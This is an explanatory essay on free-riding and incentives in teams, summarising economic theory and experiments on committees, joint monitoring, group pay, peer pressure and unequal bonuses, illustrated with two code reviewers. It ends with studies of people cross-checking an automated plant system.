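Every member gathers evidence as long as the last piece is worth more than its cost, c, to the member who gathers it. The best committee size, k*, is either the largest size at which every member gathers evidence or one more than that. Any committee larger than k*, even in its worst equilibrium, produces more social welfare than a committee of k* − 2 in which everyone gathers evidence. Social welfare is the value of the decision to all N people minus the cost of the evidence.

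The reason is that free-riding limits itself. If a large committee usually had too little evidence, another piece would be worth much more than c, and an idle member would gain by gathering it. In equilibrium, members who gather evidence only some of the time must expect another piece to be worth exactly c. The committee will still sometimes have too little evidence by chance, but the assumption about g limits the resulting loss.

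In one of their examples, a wrong decision costs each of 100 people 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the kind of mistake, and a piece of evidence costs 0.0001. The best committee has 12 members. A committee of 10 makes 78 wrong decisions in 100,000, and a committee of 11 makes 46. If all 100 people sit on the committee and each is equally likely to gather evidence, about 14 do so on average, and the committee makes about 53 wrong decisions in 100,000. Expanding the committee from 11 to 100 therefore leads to more wrong decisions, but the increase is smaller than from removing one member.

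Mukhopadhaya reached a gloomier conclusion mainly because his jurors' evidence is either "guilty" or "innocent", with no degrees in between. A second piece is then worthless while a third has some value, so g doesn't fall steadily and the theorem doesn't apply. Koriyama and Szentes let evidence vary in strength, so one member can be nearly certain while another only leans one way. Their assumption holds, for instance, if the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve and the evidence is precise enough. Even a late piece can then be strong enough to change the decision. Their members also tell one another how strong their evidence is, which a simple vote doesn't allow.

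The theorem is much less reassuring for small teams. If the best committee has two members, the theorem guarantees only that a larger one is better than no committee, and if the best has three, that a larger one is better than a single member. A company deciding whether Omar should join Ruth therefore learns little from it, but one with a panel of fifteen can worry less about having a few people too many. The example also assumes that evidence is extremely easy to obtain, since each person loses at least 3,000 times as much from a mistake as from obtaining a piece of evidence.

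The effort needed to start gathering evidence also matters. César Martinelli showed in 2006 that if the first bit of attention takes almost no effort, a very large committee is almost certain to decide correctly, because every member contributes a little. Koriyama and Szentes reply that gathering evidence usually requires some fixed effort. A juror, for example, has to sit through the trial even if they learn nothing from it.

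### Committees in the laboratory

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2015), in *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, tested these ideas with 406 students in Pittsburgh. Groups had to guess whether a jar was red or blue, and every member earned 100 points if the majority was right. Before voting, each member could draw a ball from the jar for 5, 8 or 25 points. The ball matched the jar's colour either 70 or 100 per cent of the time. Members had to vote even if they hadn't drawn a ball. The table leaves out the 25-point cost, which the researchers tested only in groups of three.

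| Accuracy of a ball | Cost | Group size | Bought a ball: theory | Bought a ball: actual | Group right: theory | Group right: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 70% | 5 | 7 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 70% | 8 | 3 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 70% | 8 | 13 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
| 100% | 8 | 3 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
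| 100% | 8 | 7 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

When a ball was right only 70 per cent of the time, larger groups did better, although the theory predicted they would do worse. At a cost of 8 points, nobody in a group of seven or thirteen should have bought a ball, but about half did. People in groups of three also bought less than predicted, which made the small groups look worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that the students may have made mistakes, disliked risk or ignored that others could buy balls too.

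The theory predicted behaviour much better when every ball was accurate. One ball was enough to know the answer, and people bought far fewer in groups of seven than in groups of three. The larger groups were also wrong slightly more often. Buying an accurate ball is more like running a decisive test, and buying a less accurate one is more like a review that depends on judgement, so free-riding may be a bigger problem with decisive tests. However, this experiment, like the one by Goeree and colleagues, had no groups of one.

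### Two lenders and one borrower

Having several monitors can also lead to too much monitoring. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, model two lenders who each put up half the money for a project. Only the borrower sees the project's profit. Each lender can ask for a payment and can also monitor the borrower to uncover hidden profit. If the lenders monitor with efforts p₁ and p₂, they uncover a share p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ of the profit, which they divide equally. Two independent reviewers with those catch rates would together catch the same share of errors.

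If the lenders act as one, they increase monitoring until its marginal cost equals the extra profit it shifts from the borrower to them. For example, if profits are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the lenders stop increasing monitoring of a project that earns 1.5 when the marginal cost reaches 0.5.

If the lenders share a monitor but negotiate their payments separately, they increase monitoring until its marginal cost reaches 1, because each pays only half of the monitor's bill. When one lender gets the borrower to accept more monitoring, the borrower pays the other lender less, which leaves more for the first. This gain exactly offsets the half of the extra recoveries that the first lender must give to the other, so sharing recoveries doesn't make either lender hold back. Both lenders and the borrower end up worse off than if the lenders had acted as one.

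Free-riding appears when each lender monitors separately and can't verify the other's effort. A lender who does more can't rely on the other to match the increase in full. Both then monitor less than they would if they shared a monitor. When profits are high, they stop monitoring and accept a fixed payment, as with an ordinary loan. There are many equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each lender expects of the other. If each expects little monitoring, both do little, and the total can fall below what a single merged lender would choose.

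The lenders monitor "too much" in the sense that their effort affects only who gets the profit, not how large it is, so society would be better off with less monitoring. A code review can prevent real damage, so extra effort is less likely to be wasteful. But Khalil and colleagues give a reason to expect more effort from monitors who can verify each other's work. French joint auditors have to review each other's files, which gives each firm some idea of how hard the other has worked, whereas Ruth and Omar see only each other's approvals.

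## Work groups paid by joint output

Unlike French joint auditors, who can read each other's files, the partners in Holmström's model see only what the group produces. In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) recreated the partners' problem with 408 New York University undergraduates to see how people behave under the contracts theorists had proposed.

In most of the experiments, students worked in anonymous groups of six. Each student chose a number from 0 to 100 to represent effort, and choosing e cost that student e²/100 points. The computer added up the six numbers, added a random number between −40 and 40, and credited the group with 1.5 points for each unit of the total. The students then saw the group's output but not each other's choices. They played 25 rounds under one contract and 25 under another.

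The group earns the most when every student chooses an effort of 75, because the last unit of effort then costs 1.5 points and earns 1.5 points. If the six share the revenue equally, each keeps only 0.25 points per unit of their own effort, so a selfish student stops at 12.5 whatever the others do. Each student would earn about 56 points a round if all chose 75, but about 17 if all chose 12.5.

| Contract | Predicted effort | What the students did |
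|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 12.5 | The average fell from 34.9 in the first round to 18.6 in the last |
| Shares only if the group meets a target | 75 | Effort often collapsed after missed targets |
| Competition between two groups | 75 | Highest average of the group contracts, but well below 75 |
| Individual checks, 70% chance | 75 | The median student chose about 75 |
| Individual checks, 30% chance | 0 | The median student chose close to 0 |

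Under equal shares, the students began well above the selfish level and covered nearly three-quarters of the distance to it in 25 rounds.

### Why the group target failed

The target contract resembled Holmström's all-or-nothing bonus. The students shared all the revenue if output reached 450, which is six times 75, and otherwise received about 1 point each. Everyone choosing 75 is an equilibrium, but it earns each member only about 3.5 points a round on average, compared with 1 point for doing nothing. The gain is small because choosing 75 costs 56 points and bad luck makes even a fully diligent group miss the target about half the time.

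The equilibrium is also fragile. If one member chooses 30 instead of 75, the group can't reach the target even with the best luck, and the other five each lose 55 points. A student with any doubts about the others was safer doing nothing.

Noise wasn't the target contract's only problem. The contract still did clearly worse than competition between groups when Nalbantian and Schotter lowered the target to 240 and when they removed the random number.

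### Competition and individual checks

In the competition, two groups of six each shared their own revenue, but the group that produced less also paid 360 points to the other. This raised average effort more than any other group contract did, and results varied less between groups than under the target. The payments balance the budget across all twelve students. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the experimenters measured each group's output separately and so knew which group had produced less.

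Competition between teams has had mixed results in real firms. In *Team Incentives*, a field experiment at one company, ranking the teams lowered productivity by 14 per cent, while a tournament raised it by 24 per cent. Both made workers more likely to team up with people of similar ability instead of their friends. Review teams would be hard to rank fairly, since a team that received changes with few errors would find few, however carefully it read.

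Nalbantian and Schotter tested individual checks on only 30 students. Each student received 112.5 points a round, or 18.75 if they were checked and their effort was below 75. Slacking saves 56 points of effort and puts 94 points of pay at risk, so it is worthwhile unless the chance of a check is above 60 per cent. The students responded much as this calculation predicts, though some of those who started with the 30 per cent rate did a little work at first. With a larger penalty, the company could check less often.

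Groups of students that had already played 25 rounds with equal shares worked less hard under their next contract than groups that started with that contract. Good experiences didn't carry over in the same way, because students slacked under equal shares whatever they had done before. If a company changes its reviewers' pay after a long period of slack reviewing, that period may therefore still reduce their effort.

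### Group pay in real workplaces

Group pay has sometimes worked much better outside the laboratory. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that moved over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying them for their team's. Productivity rose by 14 per cent on average, and the earliest teams gained most. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the gain to teams' use of collaborative skills, which are worth less when people work alone. The most productive workers tended to join first, although many of them lost money by doing so.

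The plant changed how people worked as well as how it paid them, so the 14 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of group pay. Brahm, Feylessoufi and Singer (2022), in *The impact of formal incentives on teams*, make this objection to a group of studies and argue that the studies should compare teams with and without group pay.

*Team Incentives and Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of a team bonus in a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The chain offered the bonus to a randomly chosen half of its shops from April to June 2014. A shop had about seven workers, and the company could measure only the shop's output. The bonus raised sales by 3 per cent, and each dollar spent on it brought in $2.10 of profit. Because the shops were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that group pay can work, but the effect was small. Delfgaauw and colleagues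 found no effect in two similar experiments, in chains selling lingerie and outdoor clothing.

Brahm and colleagues suggest that group size is one reason why group pay might achieve so little. They studied the workers who restocked shelves for two drinks companies in about 175 supermarkets in Santiago, Chile. One company used performance pay and close supervision throughout. The other paid a fixed wage in 2011 but had adopted both practices by 2014. The change raised productivity by 19 per cent in small stores, where one person did the job, but had no effect in large stores with four or more workers.

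Brahm and colleagues attribute this to the large teams already working hard without the bonus, rather than to free-riding. They estimate that social motives, such as loyalty and pressure from colleagues, added about 17 percentage points more to effort under the fixed wage than under performance pay. This figure is what remains after their model accounts for everything else, so it is much less certain than the 19 per cent. If it is right, paying a close team for results can replace social motives that the company did not have to pay for.

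Another reason not to expect the gains from shops and factories in a review team is that Ruth's and Omar's efforts are substitutes when either of them can stop an error. Friebel and colleagues' analysis suggests that complementary efforts were important in the bakeries, and Brahm and colleagues found the same in the supermarkets, where a tidy storeroom made the next shift's work easier.

*The Effect of Incentives in Nonroutine Analytical Team Tasks* (2018) reports field experiments in which more than 5,000 people solved unfamiliar problems in teams, a task that may have more in common with reviewing. A bonus improved performance, even in teams that were already keen, and made teams more likely to want a leader. Encouraging teams to want a leader, without offering a bonus, improved performance by about as much. This is another point in favour of putting one reviewer in charge, though these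 teams worked on a problem together rather than checking it separately.

### Shame, guilt and reciprocity

*Peer Pressure and Partnerships* (Kandel and Lazear, 1992) explains effort above the selfish level by adding peer pressure to the theory. If each extra unit of effort spares a worker shame or guilt worth P points, a student in Nalbantian and Schotter's game with equal shares would raise effort e until its marginal cost, 2e/100, reached 0.25 + P. An effort of 75 would require a P of 1.25. The average effort corresponds to a P of 0.45 in the first round and only 0.12 in the last. Some of the early effort may have come from confusion about the game, in which case the true figures are lower.

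People can feel guilty about slacking that nobody will discover, but shame depends on somebody noticing. Sharing profits gives colleagues a reason to notice, because they lose money when someone slacks. But in a group of six, a member who takes the trouble to watch and scold a colleague gets only a sixth of the resulting gain, so people can free-ride on peer pressure too.

The clearest evidence for shame comes from supermarket cashiers. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) found that cashiers worked faster when fast colleagues were on the same shift, but only if those colleagues were facing them. Fast colleagues whom a cashier could see, but who couldn't see the cashier, made no difference, so the cashiers weren't simply copying a good example. Cashiers also responded more to colleagues whose shifts often overlapped with theirs, as one would expect if they cared about their reputation.

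The effect of guilt is harder to isolate. In Freeman, Pan and colleagues' *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (2022), people who shared their earnings equally produced about as much as people paid for their own output. Less able workers accounted for much of this result, and Freeman and colleagues suggest these workers didn't want to let their partners down.

Dutcher and Saral (2024), in *Revenue-Sharing Teams with Remote Workers*, had 135 students in Innsbruck decode strings of letters, some in a laboratory and others wherever they liked. The students first worked for themselves and then in teams of three that shared their earnings. They knew that no teammate would ever see what they did, which removed any chance of shame. Output rose when they worked in teams, even though sharing cut each student's reward per string by two-thirds.

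That result is encouraging for companies whose reviewers work from home, but the experiment wasn't a demanding test. The individual round always came first, so improvement from practice could have hidden some slacking in the group round. The only alternative the software offered was noughts and crosses, which is less tempting than the other work a busy engineer has to do.

The students in the laboratory worked less when more of their partners were remote, while remote students worked more. The two groups had been equally productive when working for themselves, and Dutcher and Saral think expectations about partners' productivity were partly responsible. An office reviewer who wrongly assumes that colleagues at home are slacking might put in less effort too.

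### Do teammates choose to look?

Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021), in *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, tested whether people use an opportunity to monitor a teammate. Their 176 students in Birmingham played 15 rounds in fixed pairs. Each member of a pair chose high or low effort. Both earned £8 if both chose high and £2 if both chose low. If they differed, the one who chose low earned £10 and the other nothing. (The students received the money for one round, drawn at random.)

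The first player chose, and the second could look at that choice before making their own. Looking was free, but a selfish player in a single round had nothing to gain from it, since low effort paid £2 more whatever the first player chose. Second players still looked about 80 per cent of the time. They usually matched high effort and nearly always matched low effort. Most of them apparently looked so that they could reciprocate.

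In some pairs, the first player learned afterwards whether the second had looked. Students in these pairs chose high effort 72 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent in pairs where the first player never found out. The difference between these averages fell just short of statistical significance, but the effect was significant in a more detailed analysis. Students showed no sign of resenting being watched.

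Drouvelis and colleagues think that letting first players see whether their partner looks at their choice helps because it identifies partners who will reciprocate. Their control groups make this less convincing, because there a computer decided whether the second player saw the choice, so looking revealed nothing about that player's intentions. Making the looking visible still raised the rate of high effort from 50 to 69 per cent, at least as large a gain as when second players decided for themselves. Perhaps first players only needed to know that their partner had seen what they did.

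### Reviewers who work apart

Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti found widespread free-riding in a virtual workplace, but also strong evidence that peer pressure could overcome it, even when the monitoring was anonymous and workers couldn't meet or threaten one another. However, people in such experiments can tell whether a colleague is working, while Omar sees only Ruth's approval.

Omar would also learn very little from results if errors were rare. Suppose one change in 100 contains an error and a careful reader catches 80 per cent of them. If Ruth approves everything unread while Omar reads carefully, an error goes live about once in 500 changes. After 500 changes, there is a 37 per cent chance that no error has gone live. Even if one has, that doesn't prove Ruth was careless. Omar therefore has little basis for disapproving of her or for reciprocating.

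Ruth could still feel guilty, since guilt doesn't depend on Omar finding out. But when a student in Dutcher and Saral's experiment left a string undecoded, the partners were certain to lose money. If Omar is reading carefully, only one in 625 of the changes Ruth skips lets through an error she would have caught. She may find it easy to believe that she is harming nobody, although none of these experiments tested how guilty people feel about such small risks.

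The company can make shame and reciprocity more effective by letting reviewers see each other's work. Each reviewer's error log could also include notes on what they checked and what they doubted, and the company could show it to the other reviewer once both have decided. Omar could then tell from good notes that Ruth had understood a change even if it had no errors, so he wouldn't have to wait for a failure to learn how she works. Keeping the same two people together should also help, as it did with the cashiers.

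## Paying identical team members unequally

Nalbantian and Schotter's target contract had an equilibrium in which everyone worked hard, but effort often collapsed anyway. A principal can remove the low-effort equilibrium by raising the bonuses. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, showed that the cheapest way to do this is sometimes to promise identical people different bonuses for the same work.

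Suppose again that Ruth checks the payments half of a change and Omar the stock half. Each half is certain to work if its reviewer makes an effort, and works half the time if not. The shop runs only if both halves work. Effort costs each reviewer 1. The company sees only whether the shop runs, so it pays each reviewer a bonus if the shop runs and nothing otherwise.

If Omar works, Ruth's effort raises the chance of success from 50 to 100 per cent, and a bonus of 2 just covers her cost. With bonuses of 2 each, it is therefore an equilibrium for both to work. But it is also an equilibrium for both to shirk. If Omar shirks, Ruth's effort raises the chance of success only from 25 to 50 per cent, which is worth 0.5 to her and costs 1. She would need a bonus of 4 to work in that case. (Strictly speaking, each bonus has to be slightly higher than the figure given here, so that nobody is indifferent.)

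To rule out the equilibrium in which both shirk, the company has to make one of them willing to work even if the other shirks. If it offers Ruth 4, she will work whatever Omar does. Omar knows this, so he no longer worries that her shirking will waste his effort, and a bonus of 2 is enough for him, which brings the total to 6. Equal bonuses would have to be 4 each, or 8 in total, because with anything less both could still shirk.

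With three people, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2, a total of 14 compared with 24 under equal pay. The first person works regardless of what the others do, the second works if they expect the first to work, and the third works if they expect both of the others to work.

### Why the remedy needs complements

Omar accepts less because Ruth's effort makes his own more valuable, so the scheme works only if their efforts are complements. Let p(k) be the probability of success when k people work. Winter proved that the cheapest scheme gives everyone a different bonus if and only if each additional worker raises this probability by more than the previous worker did. In the example, the first worker adds 25 percentage points and the second adds 50.

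The opposite holds when Ruth and Omar both read the whole change. If each catches 80 per cent of errors, the first reviewer raises the detection rate by 80 points and the second by only 16. If the company pays both of them a bonus whenever either catches an error, each bonus must be five times what a lone reviewer would need. Paying Ruth more would not let the company pay Omar less, because the surer he is that she is reading, the less his reading adds to the detection rate.

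Bose, Pal and Sappington (2008), in *Asymmetric Treatment of Identical Agents in Teams*, reach a similar conclusion when two people can choose how much to contribute, not just whether to work. In their model, the probability of success is a + b + γab, where a and b are the two contributions and γ is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. If γ is −1, this is the probability that at least one of two independent reviewers catches an error. In that case, the company does best to pay both the same and have them work at the same time. It should pay them differently only if γ is positive.

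### When the company can't trace the failure

Winter's remedy therefore suits a review divided into parts that all matter, but only if the company can't tell which part failed. If it can tell, it can pay each reviewer for their own half, and a bonus of 2 is enough for each. Unequal bonuses make more sense when a failure is hard to trace, such as a data theft in which nobody can establish how the attackers got in.

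Unequal pay also saves little when most of the work is sound to begin with. One reviewer's shirking would then rarely spoil the other's work, so neither needs much reassurance that the other will check carefully. If each half would work nine times in ten without a careful check, the cheapest bonuses are about 11.1 and 10, and unequal pay saves 5 per cent of the total instead of 25 per cent.

Reviewers who can talk to each other may not need unequal bonuses. Winter (2024), in lecture slides also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, notes that equal bonuses at the lower level are enough if people can coordinate. In the two-person example, with a bonus of 2, Ruth and Omar each earn 1 if both work and 0.5 if both shirk, so they would agree to work. Most pairs who stayed together in the weakest-link experiments found the best outcome on their own.

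### Unequal pay among substitutes

Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, disputes that equal pay is always best when team members' efforts are substitutes. In this model, a team looks for a single breakthrough, such as a new drug, for as long as it takes. The chance of finding it at any moment depends on the sum of the members' efforts. The firm can't tell who made the breakthrough, so it promises each member a fixed bonus when it comes. Each member is tempted to put off working in case a colleague makes the breakthrough first.

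The firm has to pay team members both for their effort and for not waiting for others to do the work. Waiting is less tempting for someone who already does most of the work, because less of it is left to others. If people are patient and extra effort doesn't become tiring too quickly, the firm therefore pays less for each further unit of effort from someone who is already working very hard. Two people who work equally hard then cost more than a pair in which one works a little harder and the other a little less. As a result, the firm pays at most one "leader" a high bonus and gives everyone else the same lower one.

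In Yildirim's example with three people, the leader supplies 2.11 units of effort for a bonus of 5.29, and each follower supplies 0.44 units for 0.90. But with equal efforts, the paper's formula gives three bonuses of about 2.36, which cost almost the same in total. Unequal pay can save more in other cases under the same formula. For a more patient pair, it can cut total bonuses by about 6 per cent, but the leader then does more than 95 per cent of the work, which is close to naming one responsible reviewer.

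The result also depends on people being able to delay. Yildirim shows that unequal pay can also arise in a model without time, but not because of free-riding. So the leader's bonus might suit a team that spends months hunting for a security hole, but it is a poor guide to paying two people who must approve a change by Friday.

### Three students and three bonuses

In *Treating Equals Unequally*, Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009) tested Winter's theory on 105 students in Bonn. The students played six rounds in fixed groups of three, and each chose whether to work at a cost of 90 points. In some groups, every member earned a bonus of 4 points for each unit the group produced. In others, the bonuses were 3, 4 and 5 points, assigned at random, so the total was 12 points per unit in both cases.

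With complementary efforts, a group produced 20, 40, 65 or 100 units when zero, one, two or all three students worked. A student lost 90 points by working and added only 20 units if both colleagues shirked, so working was then worthwhile only if the bonus exceeded 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 points per unit. The minimum fell to 3.6 if one colleague worked and about 2.6 if both did. Bonuses of 5, 4 and 3 should therefore have got everybody to work. With a bonus of 4 for everyone, all three shirking was still an equilibrium.

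When efforts were substitutes, the output was 20, 55, 80 or 100 units. The minimum bonuses were then in the opposite order, and the student on 3 points should have left the work to the other two.

| Efforts | Bonuses | Worked on 3 points | Worked on 4 points | Worked on 5 points | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 3, 4 and 5 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Complements | 4 each | – | 72.2% | – | 72.2% |
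| Substitutes | 3, 4 and 5 | 22.2% | 81.9% | 91.7% | 65.3% |

The difference between complements and substitutes is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also the more important result for reviewers who read the same change, because the student with the lowest bonus behaved much as a free-riding second reviewer would. Goerg and colleagues didn't test equal bonuses with substitutes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether equal pay would have done better there, or by how much.

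The evidence that unequal pay beats equal pay when efforts are complements is weaker. The gap between 91.7 and 72.2 per cent narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the first round it was only 10 percentage points. Still, the students' expectations fit the theory. With unequal bonuses, 83 per cent expected both colleagues to work, compared with 62 per cent when everyone received 4 points.

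### Cheaper ways to get both to work

In Winter's example, Ruth and Omar know each other's bonuses, can't see each other's effort and can't change how the company divides the work. The company can often save money by changing one of these conditions. The table shows the least it has to pay Ruth and Omar under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal bonuses that both know | 4 and 4 | 8 |
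| Unequal bonuses that both know | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Secret bonuses | About 2.67 each | About 5.33 |
| A separate bonus for each half | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Omar sees whether Ruth worked before he decides | 1.33 for Ruth, 2 for Omar | 3.33 |
| Ruth checks both halves | 2.67 | 2.67 |

*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) proposes secret bonuses. The scheme can be pictured as a long ladder. The company puts Ruth and Omar on neighbouring rungs and tells each of them only their own rung. Anyone on the bottom rung gets a bonus of 4, which is enough to make them work whatever the other person does. Someone on the second rung thinks there is an even chance that the other person is on the bottom rung and certain to work, so a bonus of 2.67 is enough. Someone on the third rung can then count on a colleague on the second to work, and so on up the ladder. Only the top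 rung gets 2, because the person there knows the other is one rung below and will work. If the ladder is long enough, both will almost always receive 2.67.

Halac and colleagues conclude that when bonuses are secret, paying identical people equally costs the company least. The saving disappears if people can prove to one another what the company offered them. The scheme also requires careful reasoning from them. In the first round of Goerg and colleagues' experiment, the better-paid students guessed 42 per cent of the time that the student on 3 points would shirk, even though the argument had only three steps. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on its staff following an argument with dozens of steps.

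If Omar can see whether Ruth has worked, the company saves much more. With a bonus of 2, he works if she does and shirks if she doesn't. Ruth's effort therefore raises the chance of success from 25 to 100 per cent, so a bonus of only 1.33 is enough to make her work. Bose and colleagues also find that, when team members' efforts are complements, the company should have them work in sequence and pay the first one less, even though that person contributes more.

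The last row gives a company the most reason not to add a reviewer. If Ruth has time to check both halves, the company can pay her less than half of what it would have to pay the pair under Winter's scheme. Her effort costs 2, and she needs no extra pay to protect her against a colleague's shirking.

Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, lets the firm choose how to divide the work. Suppose two consultants must analyse data and write a report. If one does the analysis and the other writes the report, neither part is any use without the other. If each does half of both tasks, a client who gets only one person's work still has half of what they need. Hatakeyama proves that the cheapest arrangement has each person in turn add the same amount to the probability of success, and that everyone receives the same bonus. With two people, if effort costs each of them 1, each receives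 a bonus of 2.

The proof assumes that the firm can choose its technology very freely, including one with which an idle team always fails. Reviewers differ because most changes work even if nobody reads them. But the advice to even out what each person adds is still useful. If Ruth reads half of the changes and Omar reads the other half, neither makes the other's work more or less valuable, so unequal bonuses have no purpose.

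### When a raise reduces effort

Having Omar watch Ruth is cheap because he would stop working if she stopped. If the company raised his bonus above 4, he would work anyway, so Ruth could shirk and still have a 50 per cent chance of her bonus. In *Can Higher Bonuses Lead to Less Effort?*, Klor, Kube and colleagues (2014) use the term incentive reversal for cases like this, where everybody gets a raise and total effort falls.

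*An Experimental Study of Incentive Reversal in Sequential and Simultaneous Games* (Jalali, Nasrollahi and Hatefi Madjumerd, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment in Iran with the same figures. In one game, two people produce 50 units if neither works, 70 if one does and 100 if both do. Working costs each of them 1,000 points, and the second person sees whether the first worked.

1. At first, the bonuses are 28 points per unit for the first person and 43 for the second. If the first has worked, the second gains 43 × 30 = 1,290 by working too. If the first has shirked, the second gains only 43 × 20 = 860, which doesn't cover the cost. So the second person copies the first.
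2. The first person therefore earns 2,800 − 1,000 = 1,800 by working and 28 × 50 = 1,400 by shirking, and decides to work. The pair produces 100 units.
3. The bonuses then rise to 31 and 60. The second person now gains at least 60 × 20 = 1,200 by working, and does so whatever the first has done.
4. The first person earns 3,100 − 1,000 = 2,100 by working and 31 × 70 = 2,170 by shirking, and decides to shirk. Output falls to 70 units.

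According to Jalali and colleagues, the original experiment found this reversal when people moved in sequence but not when they moved at the same time, as the theory predicts. Their results, from 182 students, are less clear. When people moved in sequence, the first movers worked 54 per cent of the time for the lower bonuses and less than half the time for the higher ones. But the second movers worked more for the higher bonuses, so average output rose only from 75.3 to 75.6 units, while the bonus bill grew by 28 per cent.

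The first movers also worked less for higher bonuses when both people chose at the same time. The theory predicts no change there, since they had no influence over their partner to lose. So something other than lost influence may explain part of the drop in the sequential games too. Together, the two experiments make incentive reversal plausible, but they don't show that a raise will usually lower a team's output.

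A company could also cause the problem without changing anyone's pay, because, as Klor and colleagues point out, making the work easier has the same effect as a higher bonus. Suppose Omar gets a tool that cuts the cost of checking his half from 1 to 0.4. With a bonus of 2, he will now check it even if Ruth has shirked. Ruth used to work for a bonus of 1.33 because his effort depended on hers. Now that it doesn't, 1.33 is no longer enough to make her work.

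### Fairness and the law

Under Winter's scheme, Ruth earns twice as much as Omar for the same work, and he may resent it. Goerg and colleagues calculated that even mild resentment could ruin the scheme. The weak point is the student with the highest bonus. If only that student worked, the other two would earn 120 and 160 points without working, while the worker would earn 110. A student who minded earning less than the others even a sixth as much as losing money might prefer to shirk too, and the students could then no longer rely on one another to work.

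In the laboratory, the students with the highest bonus worked 97 per cent of the time, and those with the lowest still worked nearly 90 per cent of the time when efforts were complements. But these students had little reason to take the inequality personally, because a random draw had set their bonuses, the session lasted about 70 minutes, and the gap was from 3 to 5 points, not from 2 to 4. An engineer whose manager chose to pay a colleague double every month might react differently.

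Goerg and colleagues suggest ways to make unequal rewards easier to accept. A firm can reward someone with a title such as "team captain" instead of money, or it can pay by seniority, so that everyone can expect a turn at the higher pay. Ruth and Omar could receive the larger bonus in alternate months, as long as both knew whose month it was.

Choosing who receives more also raises a legal problem. Hatakeyama notes that laws in Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States protect historically under-represented groups in hiring or promotion. "Discrimination" in Winter's theory means only that identical people receive different bonuses, and the company saves the same amount whoever gets the larger one. A prejudiced manager could therefore favour one group at no cost to the company. A lottery or a fixed rota would make this harder.

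Small differences between people can disguise how arbitrary the unequal pay is. In Winter's slides, three people have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the cheapest bonuses are 8, about 4 and about 2. The company could truthfully say that the first person finds the work easiest, although the difference is far too small to justify double the pay. Rules that make pay public might not help. Halac and colleagues argue that such rules could lead a firm to replace equal secret bonuses with unequal public ones.

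A company that wants to avoid the dispute could instead divide the work unevenly. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) shows that equal bonuses can be the cheapest when some people's efforts matter more than others'. Suppose that without a careful check, Ruth's part of the change would work half the time and Omar's two-thirds of the time. Ruth is then willing to work for a bonus of 3 even if Omar shirks, and Omar is willing to work for 3 if he knows that Ruth will work.

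## Pairs who inspect the same items: laboratory tests and hospital wards

In the experiments on unequal bonuses, participants chose their effort at a fixed price. A reviewer's effort is harder to measure, because people can look at something without taking it in. Since 2007, psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have run experiments in which people search for faults, alone or with a partner, while a computer records what they look at.

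### Two people watching a chemical plant

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, almost all students, each do three jobs in a control-room simulation: use mental arithmetic to order chemicals, open and close valves in the right sequence to change a coolant, and monitor an automated system that managed a series of reaction chambers.

For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. If the participant did nothing, the chamber disappeared after five seconds. Checking the diagnosis required opening the two readings it depended on, and each click added three seconds. The researchers counted a full cross-check only if the participant opened both. Participants saw 144 chambers in about 48 minutes, and every check took attention away from the arithmetic and the valves.

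Some participants worked alone. The experimenters introduced each of the others to a partner, who sat behind a partition and had the same monitoring job. They told each pair that both partners were responsible for the job and that only their joint result would count. If one partner spotted a failure, the other would get no alert but would share the credit.

| | Chambers fully checked, out of 144 | Chambers left unchecked |
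|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 22% |
| One person with a partner | 84.6 | 41% |
| The two partners together | 125.0 | 13% |

People with a partner made a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. Two partners together made about 169 checks, 50% more than one person working alone, but covered only 13 more chambers because they often checked the same ones. If both had worked as hard as people working alone and chosen chambers independently, they would have covered about 137 chambers.

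Cymek and colleagues go too far in concluding that loafing can cancel out the whole benefit of a second person. They base this on the difference between 125 and 112, which was not statistically significant, but there seem to have been only nine pairs. Those pairs left 40 per cent fewer chambers unchecked than people working alone did. Chance could produce a difference of that size with so few pairs, but the experiment can't rule out a real benefit.

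The trend over the 48-minute session is more worrying, because real operators work much longer shifts. The pairs' lead came mostly from the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone checked slightly more as time went on and people with a partner checked slightly less, so most of the lead disappeared.

### When people expect individual feedback

The automated system in that experiment never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier Berlin experiment with 46 people that did include failures. People with a partner checked less than people working alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Another group also had partners, but the experimenters said they would track each person's monitoring and report back on it afterwards. This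 group loafed less.

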